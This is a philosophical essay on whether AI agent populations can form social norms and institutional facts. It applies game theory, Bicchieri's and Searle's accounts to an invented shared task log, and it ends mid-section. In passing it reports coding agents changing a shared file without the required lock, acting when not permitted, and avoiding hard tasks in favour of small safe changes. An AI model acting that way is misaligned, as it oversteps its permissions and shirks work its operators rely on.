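# Whether AI agents can develop social norms that give reasons for action

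## What norms, reasons and institutional facts are, and which AI systems are in question

Social norms are the informal rules of a group, such as how loudly to talk on a train or who goes first at a door. Philosophers and social scientists developed their theories of norms for humans, but engineers now also run groups of AI agents. These agents are language models that run in a loop with memory and tools, so they can take actions as well as answer questions. They settle into shared ways of doing things, object to one another's conduct and write rules that other agents then follow. Whether any of this amounts to social norms, and whether such norms could give anyone a reason to act, depends on what "norm" and "reason" mean. Each word has several meanings, which a small example helps to distinguish.

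### The task log

Several AI agents share a queue of jobs on a software project. The operator, the person who set them running, has told them only to work through the queue and keep notes in a shared file. One of them, agent 3, opens the file, writes its name next to job 14 and starts work. The others read the file before they choose, see the name and leave job 14 alone. After a few days, they all work this way, and the first agent to enter its name next to a job holds that job until it finishes or deletes its name.

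No software enforces this, and the operator has never looked at the file. Any agent could do job 14 and submit the result, and now and then one does. The holder then usually writes a complaint in the file, and other agents sometimes refuse to accept the intruder's work into the project. Eventually an agent adds a line at the top of the file: "First name against a job holds it." Agents that start later have no memory of the earlier days, but they read the line and follow it.

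The case is invented, but engineers have built similar systems. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions early in 2026. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file into a shared folder and removed the file when it had finished. No lead agent gave orders, and the agents had no other built-in means of communication. But Carlini designed the rule himself, and git, the project's version-control software, enforced it by making the second agent choose again when two claimed the same task.

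Engineers at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, first gave their agents equal status and a shared file for claiming tasks, with a lock to stop two agents from claiming the same task. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them, and that some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. A later account by Cursor adds that agents tried to lock and unlock when they were not allowed to. The engineers changed the arrangement themselves, eventually dividing the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out. Shared task lists are now also a product feature. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental mode in which agents pick the next free task from a common list, again with file locking to prevent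 simultaneous claims.

*Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) treats norms as soft constraints, which agents can violate, and the system has to deal with the violations. The paper is about programs built as interacting agents, and was written long before language models could play that part. If git stops an agent from claiming a task twice, the agent has not complied with a norm, just as a driver isn't obeying the speed limit if the car can go no faster. Lin's agents could at least break the rule, although forgetting to release a lock looks more like a malfunction than a violation. The task log has no lock, so that whatever keeps the agents off job 14 isn't the software.

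### Regularities, conventions and social norms

A regularity is a pattern in what agents do, whether or not anyone expects or demands it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which most people do, but not because others do.

A convention is a pattern of behavior that solves a coordination problem, and each person follows it because the others do. For example, people put the fork to the left of the plate. The right would work just as well, but once everyone else uses the left, nobody gains by switching.

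A social norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow, and they treat breaking it as wrong or punishable. It need not be written down. Setman and Kelly (2020) mention the rules about how close to stand to someone while talking. A person who stands too close may get a frown or see the other step back. Either response is a mild sanction. A sanction is anything that encourages compliance or discourages a breach, from a complaint to exclusion. Theorists disagree about what else a social norm requires. They also disagree about how much sanctions matter, since people often follow a norm when nobody could catch them breaking it.

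Someone who wants to coordinate with others has every incentive to follow a convention, but conforming to a social norm is almost never in the individual's immediate interest, according to the same encyclopedia entry. Social norms therefore depend on expectations about what people *ought* to do.

Whether the task log shows a mere regularity, a convention or a social norm depends on its details. If the agents picked jobs at random from a very long queue and rarely collided, that would be a mere regularity. If they stay off job 14 because agent 3's name is there and they would waste effort duplicating its work, they have something close to a convention. The complaints and refusals suggest a social norm. They matter most when an agent would do better by breaking the rule, for example because job 14 is easy and every unclaimed job is hard. This situation is plausible, since Lin found that agents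 in a later version of the Cursor arrangement, still without any hierarchy, avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead.

### Reasons for action

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons from normative reasons. A motivating reason is a consideration that an agent acts on, while a normative reason is one that really counts in favour of an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates both with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and may also be what motivates her. But a corrupt Chancellor may act because the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which is not a normative reason for a Chancellor to introduce it.

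One normative reason can also outweigh another. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, even if the embarrassment it would cause someone is a stronger reason to keep quiet. So even if the task log gives an agent a reason to leave job 14 alone, it doesn't follow that the agent ought, all things considered, to leave it alone.

Suppose an agent writes in its working notes, "Job 14 is taken, moving on to job 15." If AI agents have motivating reasons at all, agent 3's name in the file seems to be one. Usually something also counts in favour of moving on, because doing the same job twice is wasteful. That would be true even without a rule, as long as the name was good evidence that someone was already doing the job. The harder question is whether the rule adds anything to this reason.

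### Brute facts and institutional facts

Suppose a grocer delivers potatoes and the customer now owes money for them. In *On Brute Facts*, Anscombe asked whether the debt consists in anything beyond such facts as the order, the delivery and the bill. Those facts are brute in relation to the debt, and they amount to a debt only against the background of a practice of buying and selling. John Searle later built a general theory on this contrast. Smith and Searle (2003), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, explain that brute facts, such as the existence of the planet Earth, can exist independently of human beings and their institutions, while institutional facts, such as the existence of Utah, cannot. Searle remarked in *What is an Institution?* that economics deals largely with institutional facts, such as those about money and employment.

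It is a brute fact that a line in the task log contains the characters "agent 3". That agent 3 *holds* job 14 is an institutional fact, if it is a fact at all. The job itself is the same whoever holds it. Searle argues that institutional facts depend on collective acceptance, the shared attitude by which a group gives something a status. It is unclear whether a file and the programs that consult it can supply that attitude.

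### Norms in force and legitimate norms

A norm is in force when it guides conduct in a group, whatever its merit. Legitimacy is the moral standing of a rule or rule-maker to direct people, regardless of whether it succeeds in doing so. In an office where everyone expects the women to take the minutes, and colleagues turn cold towards a woman who declines, the norm is in force even though nobody ever had the standing to impose it. Its survival doesn't count in its favour either. *Social Norms* points out that discriminatory, inefficient and widely unpopular norms persist, and cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri on corruption, which can persist even when it brings a society to the brink of collapse.

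### AI agents, memory and populations

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of agent in question as a model plus a harness, which is code that repeatedly calls the model, runs the tool calls in its output and feeds back the results, without a person guiding each step. The model keeps nothing between calls, so any memory the agent has comes from text that the harness or the agent stores and later gives back to the model. In Carlini's project, every session began in a fresh environment with no context, so he instructed the agents to maintain progress files that new sessions could start from.

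This makes written records more important than they are in most human groups. A new employee learns the rules of a workplace by watching others and making mistakes, and remembers them from day to day. An agent that joins the task log can rely only on what is in the file and on what its training has disposed it to do. If someone deleted the file, the practice might disappear, unless the agents were disposed to invent it again.

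How much of an agent is such a system? Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, advise against a yes-or-no answer. They treat agency as a profile along seven dimensions:

- representation of the environment and of one's own state
- goal-directedness
- expectation, the capacity to assign expected values to the available behaviours
- decision-making
- planning and self-monitoring
- learning from feedback
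- autonomy

Even a robotic vacuum cleaner has a profile on this scheme, though a low one. Chai and Railton do not include "self-regulation in light of norms" among the seven. They list it with the further capacities of more sophisticated agents, such as self-reflection and an understanding of other minds. They add that humans still mostly set the goals of present AI systems, which choose only the sub-goals and the means. An AI agent could therefore claim jobs and plan its work competently but lack the capacity for self-regulation that following a norm may require.

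A population is a set of AI agents that interact repeatedly and can affect one another's conduct. A chatbot that answers millions of people is not a population, however many copies of it run at once. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that commercial chatbots serve billions of users but form no lasting relationships and do not influence one another. If they all answer politely, this regularity has a common cause in their training.

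Lee and colleagues require much more of a population before they call it a society. Its members must have objectives of their own, which they could pursue against one another or against the system, and they must live under shared rules, make their own decisions and interact on a large scale over time. A coding team whose agents all serve one goal fails this test, and so do the agents in the task log. The standard may be right for a society, but it seems too strict for a norm, since the cooks in a restaurant kitchen share one goal and still have firm rules about who may use whose knives. The cooks also have interests of their own, though, and a norm makes little difference where nobody would gain from breaking it. The question of whose behavior a pattern reflects applies more directly to norms. Trading algorithms interact constantly, but Lee and colleagues attribute the resulting patterns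 to the firms because the algorithms rigidly execute their firms' strategies. The agents in the task log have more latitude, but it would take evidence to determine whether they have enough for the rule to be theirs rather than their operator's or their developer's.

### Many copies of one model

The agents in such a group are often copies of a single model. In Anthropic's agent teams, each member runs on the lead agent's model unless someone chooses another. Copies of one model had the same training and tend to respond alike to the same text, so their agreement on a rule may be little better evidence that the rule suits them than a single copy's answer. Human groups have this problem only in a mild form. When people of different backgrounds settle on the same rule, their agreement is some evidence that it suits them, because any of them might have held out.

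Carlini saw his agents do the same thing when they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel. Each would hit the same bug, fix it and overwrite the others' fixes. This is weak evidence about copies, because compiling the kernel was one giant task and every agent had to get past the same bug. Sixteen human programmers without a plan might have overwritten each other's work too.

In the task log example, each copy might stay off a job with another's name on it whatever the other agents did, simply because it had learned the habit from human project records. The pattern would then be more like tooth-brushing than fork-laying. An experimenter could test this by changing what the other agents do and observing whether the agent under study changes its behavior in response. Copies can pass this test because a convention requires only that each agent respond to the others, and agents that share all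 their parameters may still be working from different files and histories. Independent endorsement requires more, and copies that coordinate perfectly may still lack it.

### Three questions about the task log

In ordinary speech, "norm" tends to suggest approval, so people easily confuse three questions: whether a group has a norm, whether the norm gives anyone a reason, and whether the norm is legitimate.

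Suppose agent 3 crashes while its name is listed against job 14, as some of Lin's agents crashed while holding locks. Half the queue is waiting for that job, but the other agents still leave it alone and complain about any agent that touches it. On most accounts, this is a norm in force. Yet it is hard to find a reason to comply with it, since no one is doing the job and the delay holds up other work. A defender of the rule could reply that agents can rely on a rule only if they follow it in awkward cases too. Perhaps that gives them some reason to comply, but showing that it does takes an argument beyond the fact that the norm exists.

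Suppose the agents develop a habit of claiming one customer's jobs first and another's only when no others remain, and they refuse the work of any agent that departs from this order. An agent with work to deliver has a reason to comply, because its effort is wasted if the others refuse its work. But nobody gave the agents the authority to rank the customers, and the customer ranked last has no one to complain to.

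A rule can also be legitimate without being in force. For example, an operator might have every right to write a rule for sharing out the jobs, but the agents might ignore it.

### Five views

Five philosophical views give different answers. On the most permissive view, a group has a norm wherever its members expect compliance from one another and sanction breaches, so the complaints in the task log may be nearly enough to establish one. On a view that starts from institutional facts, agent 3 has job 14 only if the group collectively accepts that it does. A norm exists on a more demanding account only if the agents take the rule itself as a reason, beyond the trouble they avoid by following it. Sceptics about authority accept that a norm can be fully in force but deny that this alone gives anyone a good reason to comply. The view that concerns legitimacy most directly requires a responsible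 person whom others can ask to justify the norm, blame for it and expect to change it.

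## The view that norms are patterns of expectation and sanction

On the most permissive of the five views, a norm needs only mutual expectations, a wish to comply as long as others do, and perhaps some sanctions. Members of the group need not have agreed on the rule or considered whether it is a good one. Philosophers developed this view to explain human norms. If it is right about humans, groups of AI agents could have norms as real as ours, because expecting, preferring and sanctioning do not obviously require a human mind.

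### Conventions

Suppose two agents can record their claims in either a queue file or a notes file, and each checks only the file it writes in. If they choose the same file, they see each other's claims and avoid duplicate work, so each gets a payoff of 1. If they choose different files, both get 0. The first number in each cell is agent A's payoff.

| | B uses the queue file | B uses the notes file |
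|---|---|---|
| **A uses the queue file** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses the notes file** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both use the queue file, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better by switching alone. The same is true if both use the notes file. Agent A should use the queue file if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so, and B must make the same guess about A. A precedent can settle which file they use. If both used the queue file yesterday, each has some grounds to expect the other to use it today, and when both act on that expectation, they fulfill it.

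David Lewis built his account in *Convention* (1969) on games of this kind. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, quotes his definition. A regularity is a convention in a population if almost everyone conforms to it, expects almost everyone else to conform, and prefers that any further person conform as long as almost everyone does. They must also have roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes, and there must be an alternative regularity that they would have preferred any further person to follow if almost everyone had followed it. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

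The alternative is important because it makes conventions arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention notes that we all eat and sleep, but that these are not conventions. Lewis's definition requires neither a rule-maker nor a punishment. Bicchieri mentions the hand signals traders use on a stock exchange floor. A trader who gets the signal wrong loses a chance to trade, but nobody condemns her.

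AI agents seem able to meet these conditions. Common knowledge is the hardest to meet. A shared file comes close to providing it because every agent reads the file before choosing a job and can infer that the others have read it too.

### Rules that someone gains by breaking

Now suppose the operator of the task log starts scoring each agent on the jobs it finishes. Agents A and B can each respect the other's claims or grab easy jobs regardless of whose name is on them. If both respect claims, each scores 3. If both grab, they get in each other's way and each scores 1. If only one grabs, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each agent scores more by grabbing, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

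Lewis's account cannot explain why agents would respect claims here, because respecting claims isn't an equilibrium. Bicchieri argues that a social norm changes the game itself. On her definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to situations of this kind, and prefer to conform to it on two conditions:

- **Empirical expectations:** they believe that enough others conform.
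- **Normative expectations:** they believe that enough others expect them to conform, and perhaps also prefer it and may sanction them.

The preference is therefore conditional, which distinguishes norms from habits such as brushing one's teeth. Moral rules also differ from social norms on this account, since someone who refuses to kill would still refuse if killing became common.

Bicchieri writes an agent's utility as its payoff minus a penalty. The penalty is k times the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes to anyone other than the agent committing it, where k measures how sensitive an agent is to the norm and can differ between agents. In this case the norm requires an agent to respect the claims of any agent that respects its claims, and requires nothing of it towards an agent that grabs.

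If A grabs while B respects claims, B's payoff falls from 3 to 0, so A's utility is 5 − 3k. Respecting claims would give A 3, which is better when k is greater than 2/3. The penalty also applies to the victim, because on Bicchieri's account an agent sensitive to a norm dislikes suffering a breach as well as committing one.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's score | A's utility | A's utility if k = 1 |
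|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | Respect | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grab | Respect | 5 | 5 − 3k | 2 |
| Respect | Grab | 0 | −3k | −3 |
| Grab | Grab | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If k is 1 for both agents, each now does best by respecting claims when the other respects them (a payoff of 3 rather than 2), but still does best by grabbing when the other grabs (1 rather than −3). The dilemma has become a coordination game with two equilibria, and both agents are better off in the one where they respect claims.

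The equilibrium they reach depends on what they expect each other to do. Let q be the probability A assigns to B respecting claims. With k at 1, A expects 3q − 3(1 − q) from respecting claims and 2q + (1 − q) from grabbing. The first is larger only if q is above 4/5. So an agent that cares about the norm will still break it if it seriously doubts that the others will follow it. Bicchieri uses the same reasoning to explain why cooperation in experiments with people often starts high and drops quickly once some players defect.

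A norm can also exist when nobody is following it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could put them in debt by offering help. They hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share. An observer who counted only acts of sharing would have missed the norm, although it explained much of what people did.

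Agent A may respect claims out of kindness. Bicchieri suggests distinguishing kindness from norm-following by making someone choose between cooperating with a defector and defecting on a cooperator. A benevolent person would rather lose out, provided the loss isn't too large, but someone who only follows the norm has no reason to choose to lose. In the table, the norm-follower gets 2 from one outcome and −3 from the other. The distinction matters for language models because developers train them to be helpful. An agent that leaves job 14 alone out of trained considerateness might do so even among agents that ignored every claim.

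### Whether AI agents have the right states of mind

Bicchieri treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which may become apparent only when something goes wrong. To test a person who always tells the truth, she asks whether he would continue if he found that other people systematically lied. If he wouldn't, his preference for honesty was conditional all along, even if he had never thought about it. This account offers a reply to the objection that the definition cannot apply to language models because they don't believe or prefer anything.

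An experimenter could test this more directly in an AI agent than in a human, by rewriting the file to show agents routinely taking jobs that others have claimed. If the agent then starts taking claimed jobs too, it has the conditional disposition that the definition requires, one that depends on what it expects other agents to do.

People often follow norms without conscious thought, so it would be odd to require conscious thought of machines. Bicchieri describes experiments by the psychologists Latané and Darley in which subjects were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present, but were unaware of this influence. Other people who heard the experiments described in detail predicted that the number of bystanders would make no difference. If people understand the causes of their own conduct this badly, requiring conscious endorsement would rule out much of human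 norm-following. This argument removes one reason for excluding AI agents, but it doesn't show that they have the dispositions that norm-following requires.

### Rules in equilibrium

Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala extend the approach to institutions such as property and money, which they describe as rules in equilibrium. Some theorists had treated institutions as rules and others as equilibria, but a rule has no effect if nobody has an incentive to follow it, and animals can reach an equilibrium without representing any rule. On their account, an institution is a rule that the participants represent and that each has an incentive to follow as long as the others do.

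The line at the top of the task log fits this description well. Suppose two agents both want job 14. If one takes it and the other leaves it, the taker gets 2 and the other gets 1 from a less attractive job. If both take it or both leave it, they get nothing. Each agent prefers to be the one that takes the job, so they need some way to choose. They can use the order of the names in the file, with the agent listed first taking the job and the other leaving it. An agent that expects the other to follow this rule can only lose by departing from it.

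On this account, "agent 3 holds job 14" is shorthand for the instructions that agent 3 do the job and that everyone else stay away from it. The statement is true as long as the agents follow those instructions. This makes the institutional fact much less mysterious, though Searle, who holds that such facts rest on collective acceptance, would say that the account leaves out the status the group confers.

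### Norms without payoffs

These accounts all need payoffs, and it is hard to say what finishing job 14 is worth to a language model. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory that doesn't use them. The group, based largely at Google DeepMind, extended it in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026). They object that relying on payoffs means reducing much of social life to a few numbers, and that small changes in those numbers can reverse the result.

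According to this theory, people instead act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. They in effect ask what someone like them does in a situation like this, and answer from memory and culture. The theory is about humans, but it models the human mind on language models, so its definitions apply to AI agents with little adjustment.

Leibo and colleagues call behavior normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A convention, for them, is a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. It need not solve a coordination problem, and nobody has to prefer it. It has generic scope if it holds among a large group of mostly strangers, unlike one family's way of celebrating birthdays. A sanction is an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval.

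The 2026 paper defines an agent as sensitive to convention if replacing its memories of people doing one thing in a certain situation with memories of people doing another would make it less likely to do the first and more likely to do the second. Similarly, an agent is sensitive to sanctions if adding memories of people meeting with disapproval for an act would make it less likely to perform that act. For a human, these edits are a thought experiment, but if an agent's memory is a text file, anyone with access to the file can make them.

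On this theory, sanctions work mainly by informing people about what others expect. When someone remarks to a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister doesn't hear it or suffer from it, but the friend learns something about what people expect of prime ministers. Similarly, a complaint in the task log can change what every later agent does, even if the agent it criticizes never reads it. The theory may therefore apply to AI agents even if, as a familiar objection holds, an agent with no feelings and perhaps no future has nothing to fear from a complaint.

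It also helps with an old puzzle about enforcement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms, everyone benefits if someone punishes a rule-breaker, but punishing usually burdens the punisher, so each person would rather leave it to others. A second norm requiring punishment would itself need enforcing. Leibo and colleagues avoid this regress by making sanctioning itself conventional, so that people sanction because others have sanctioned before. But precedent would have to outweigh the burden of punishing, and how often it does is an empirical question.

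Leibo and colleagues also distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone. They suggest that explicit norms begin in memory and that repeated use can build them into the network that completes patterns. For an AI agent, explicit norms roughly correspond to the text of the task log, and implicit norms to the habits it has from training. They think implicit norms usually override explicit ones when the two conflict, and point out that changing a model's parameters changes its behavior more robustly than prompting does. An agent with a strong trained tendency to unblock stalled work might therefore take over job 14 whatever is written in the file.

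The 2026 paper conjectures that populations of this kind will tend to maintain their established norms, since sanctions encourage compliance and each sanction is a precedent for the next. It also conjectures that newcomers will adopt the existing norms by watching what others sanction. Leibo and colleagues add that norms need not be fair or efficient, and that changing one generally takes collective action, because a single dissenter sets only a weak precedent.

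They argue that this theory is preferable to the payoff-based ones because it explains the same facts with a single mechanism. But a network that has absorbed a whole culture contains far more assumptions than a table of payoffs, even if nobody had to write them down, so the theory is less economical than it sounds. And because such a network could complete almost any pattern, the theory makes firm predictions only once someone specifies what the network has learned. Still, *Beyond Homo Economicus* (2000), a review of theories of social norms, also concludes that we soon need explanations other than expected-utility maximization. Bicchieri herself offers her utility function as a reconstruction, not as a description of how people think. The dispute matters less for AI agents than it might seem, since both sides explain norms by how agents respond to one another.

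### Learning what the norms are

A population can keep its norms only if newcomers can find out what they are. Leibo and colleagues draw on work by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and the political scientist Barry Weingast for the idea that sanctions sort behavior into acceptable and unacceptable. Hadfield uses the term "normative competence" for the skill of working out how a community sorts behavior and acting accordingly. An agent could have this competence without belonging to the community, just as an anthropologist might learn to predict everything a village will disapprove of and still be a visitor.

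Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built an early model of such learning in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*. Their agents were planning programs, not language models, in a simulated world where they gathered apples and could clean a river whose pollution slowed the apples' growth. Each agent assumed that the others shared some set of norms and tried to infer which ones by watching them and updating the probability of each of 68 candidate rules. If another agent passed up apples within easy reach, for example, that was evidence of a rule against taking them.

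Three experienced agents followed five of these rules, and a newcomer learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods had needed millions. By the end, the newcomer had found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real. Learners sometimes mistook a regularity for a norm. For instance, some concluded that it was forbidden to move when the river was more than 55% dirty, but the river never got that dirty because agents kept cleaning it.

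On the expectation view, a mistaken belief like this can be self-fulfilling. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also put together three agents that began with no strong belief in any rule. Each agent tried out rules it thought might be in force, which gave the others evidence for those rules, and eventually they converged on a shared set. This happened without sanctions, and many of the resulting rules served no purpose.

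The researchers then tested whether norms could survive as old agents died and were replaced by newcomers who didn't know the rules. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations such as cleaning the river disappeared even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to only one role, so newcomers had few examples to learn from. The researchers also suspected that agents gave up on long tasks because every ten steps they reconsidered which rules to follow. Without its file, a group like the one in the task log might lose its more demanding rules in a similar way.

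This supports the view's claim about expectations, but it doesn't show why agents would care. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave each agent a built-in cost for violating any norm it believed in, and they say their experiments leave the question of motivation open. Their agents also had no beliefs about what others thought they ought to do. By Bicchieri's definition, they had empirical expectations but not normative ones, so it is doubtful that they converged on social norms.

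### Being punished and being wrong

Suppose a gang breaks the windows of any shop that doesn't pay it. The shopkeepers know the rule, see one another pay, and know the gang expects payment and will punish refusal. Each would stop paying if the others did and the gang lost interest. This looks like a pattern of expectation and sanction, yet a shopkeeper who refuses to pay has done nothing wrong, even by local standards. If the view counts the racket as a norm, it seems mistaken, because an act can be punished without being wrong.

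Bicchieri can reply to this objection because she distinguishes recognizing that people punish violations from recognizing that the punishment is legitimate, and only the second involves accepting a norm. A normative expectation in her sense is a belief that others think one has an *obligation*, whereas the shopkeepers believe only that the gang wants money. But she also says that this belief might be merely empirical, such as a belief that others predict one's conduct from one's past record. And she allows for norms that one group imposes on another, whose members comply mostly out of fear. The racket comes close to satisfying this looser account of norms, so defenders of the view should insist on the stricter one.

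The stricter version can explain norms by beliefs about what people ought to do without being circular, because a belief that others think one ought to do something is a psychological fact. That belief can exist whether or not anyone really ought to do it. Similarly, an anthropologist can report that a village believes in witches without believing in them herself. The view does not reduce "ought" to anything simpler, but it doesn't have to if it only aims to say what it is for a group to have a norm.

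Leibo and colleagues' account has a similar problem. They informally describe sanctions as conveying approval or disapproval, which a threat need not do. Their formal definition is broader and counts as a sanction any socially caused information that makes a previously more likely act less likely than the alternative. By that standard, a note in the task log saying that job 14 is finished would be a sanction against doing job 14. They need the informal description to exclude such cases, but that description brings back the idea of disapproval that the formal definition was meant to replace.

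So the view needs a way to distinguish disapproval from other kinds of discouragement. Bicchieri remarks that it makes no sense to resent a malfunctioning computer, but that it may be reasonable to resent a seller who knew about the fault. When an agent in the task log takes a job that another has claimed, the other agents could treat this as a fault and file something like a bug report, or they could treat it as a violation. If they excuse an agent that had no chance to see the claim, but refuse the work of one that saw it and went ahead, their response begins to look like disapproval.

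Even then, the agents might not disapprove in any deeper sense. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood (also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) hold that a group has a norm only if a significant proportion of its members themselves have attitudes that support the principle and a significant proportion know this. Bicchieri requires only beliefs about what others expect, so AI agents could satisfy her account more easily. Each could comply because it predicts that the others would object if it didn't, even if none has a conviction of its own.

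### Criticizing a norm that everyone follows

If a norm is only a pattern of expectation and sanction, it may be hard to see how anyone could object to a norm that everybody follows. Someone in an office where women always take the minutes might say that the arrangement is wrong. If "wrong" meant only "what people here sanction", she would be mistaken, since her colleagues sanction women who refuse.

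Bicchieri's account can explain how a norm that everyone follows can still have critics and why they stay quiet, because it doesn't equate the existence of a norm with its merit. She describes women who wear a veil although most of them dislike it. Each believes that others think she ought to wear it, and because everyone complies, each may take the others' compliance as a sign of conviction. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each woman's own opinion is separate from what she thinks others expect of her, so she can use it to criticize the norm. If the women learned one another's opinions, the expectations that sustain the norm might collapse.

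Leibo and colleagues can also explain where criticism comes from. Communities contain competing groups and norms, so a critic can appeal to one norm against another, as an office worker could by invoking a norm of equal treatment. But Leibo and colleagues go further than Bicchieri and treat standards of reasoning as norms too, which communities maintain by sanctioning people who violate them. They say a new scientific paradigm triumphs by winning a social struggle. Their theory easily explains what happens when a critic succeeds, but it has more difficulty explaining how she could have been right beforehand, when every community rejected her reasons.

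Defenders of the expectation view can answer that they are explaining only what puts a norm in force, not what makes it legitimate. This reply works if they claim no more than that, and the critic then needs other support for the objection.

### What the view implies for the task log

The agents in the task log know the rule, because they read it at the top of the file. They can see from the entries that others usually comply, and from the complaints that others expect them to comply too. Refusals by agents other than the holder are especially good evidence of this expectation, because those agents have no claim of their own to defend. If the agents would also stop respecting claims once they saw that others had stopped, they meet all of Bicchieri's conditions, at least where an agent would gain by taking a claimed job. If they would keep respecting claims anyway, they have only a shared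 habit, probably from training.

Leibo and colleagues would also ask why the agents complain. An agent that complains because it has read earlier complaints is continuing a convention of sanctioning, but one that would have complained anyway, because its model learned from human project records that people do, is not responding to this group's precedents. It is also debatable whether a handful of agents on one project can have a norm of generic scope, but they are closer to strangers than to a family, since each new agent arrives with no memory of the others and the rule applies to whoever opens the file.

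If the agents pass these tests, the rule is a social norm in the same sense as many human ones, whatever else the agents lack. The modest form of the expectation view leaves open whether the rule gives them any reason to comply apart from how the others will react.

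## The view that institutional facts need shared acceptance, and whether records can supply it

An expectation theorist can treat "agent 3 holds job 14" as shorthand for who does the job and who stays away from it. Searle thinks this leaves out the right that comes with holding something. *Status functions and institutional facts* (Searle 2015) replies to Hindriks and Guala, who discuss a rule much like the one in the task log, under which the first person to occupy a piece of land uses it and the other keeps off. They write the rule as instructions to the two people. Searle objects that an owner has a right to her land, which does not follow from instructions, and that she is under no instructions to do anything with it. He adds that the rule would suit seats on a bus better than land. Jobs in a queue are more like the seats.

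The difference would matter if agent 3 wrote in the file, "Agent 5 can have job 14." If agent 3 has a right to the job, this message permits agent 5 to take it, but the same message from agent 6 would not. An expectation theorist could add an instruction about how to respond to such messages, and more instructions for every other use of the right. Searle answers that no such list is enough, because instructions only regulate behavior, while a right exists only where people count one thing as another.

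### From "counts as" to declarations

The rule of driving on the right regulates something people could do anyway, but nobody could play chess without the rules of chess. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, calls rules like those of chess constitutive and gives them the form "X counts as Y in context C". In the task log, writing one's name next to an unclaimed job (X) counts as holding it (Y) among the agents that share the queue (C).

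A pocket knife cuts because of its physical structure, but a twenty-euro note can buy things only because people collectively accept it as money. Searle calls this a status function, meaning a function that a thing or person can perform only because others accept that it has a certain status. A software lock on job 14 would work without anyone's acceptance, as the knife does, but agent 3's name in the file can work only through acceptance, as the banknote does.

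The steps can build on one another. Certain noises count as a sentence, some sentences count as promises, some promises count as contracts, and one kind of contract counts as getting married. A group can also start without a rule. People may start saying they had better not decide anything until Sally arrives, and they make her the boss by treating her as the boss. The early days of the task log, before any agent had written the rule down, would be an example.

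Searle explains how this is possible with a theory of speech acts. A statement is supposed to match the world, while an order or a promise is supposed to get someone to change the world to match the words. A declaration does both at once. When the chair says "The meeting is adjourned", she ends the meeting by representing it as over. Searle argues that people create all institutional facts through representations with this structure, although they need not state them explicitly, and Sally's colleagues didn't. People also have to keep representing the facts in this way to maintain them, which is why the Russian revolutionaries wanted everyone to say "comrade" instead of the old forms of address.

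The line "First name against a job holds it" reads like a declaration. An agent that later notes "Job 14 is taken" seems to help maintain the practice, much as someone who introduces a woman as the president reinforces her position.

### Reasons that do not depend on desire

According to Searle, people create status functions because these give them power over one another. The powers, which he calls deontic, include rights, duties, permissions and authority. Anyone who recognizes such a power also recognizes a reason for action that does not depend on what they want. Someone who has promised to give a talk may wake up wanting to stay in bed, but the promise is still a reason to give the talk.

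Searle contrasts promising with driving on the right. If nobody enforced the traffic laws, his only reason to drive on the right would be that everyone else does. A promise binds him whether or not other people keep theirs, and for all he knows, most people break most of their promises. He also explains how an obligation can motivate someone who would rather not fulfill it. The desire to drink a beer is itself the reason for drinking it, but a person who has made a promise recognizes the obligation first and may come to want to fulfill it as a result. Searle compares this to accepting an unwelcome conclusion because the evidence is overwhelming. He admits that many people recognize their obligations and remain unmoved.

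This complicates the test that suits the expectation view, in which an experimenter rewrites the file to show agents taking one another's jobs. On that view, an agent that still respects claims has only a habit, but on Searle's view it might be recognizing an obligation that other agents' breaches do not cancel. The experimenter can't tell which from the result, because an agent trained to leave claimed work alone would do the same thing. It would help to test whether the agent's restraint depends on the permission of whoever holds the right. An agent that recognizes agent 3's right to job 14 should take the job if agent 3 permits it, but not if only agent 6 does.

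Searle's account leaves a gap between recognizing an obligation and having a reason to act on it. Whole societies once recognized slave owners' property rights, and this recognition moved people to return runaways, but it is hard to believe that it gave them a normative reason to do so. The theory explains how institutions motivate people better than it explains how institutions could justify what people do.

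### Why AI agents fall short on Searle's view of minds

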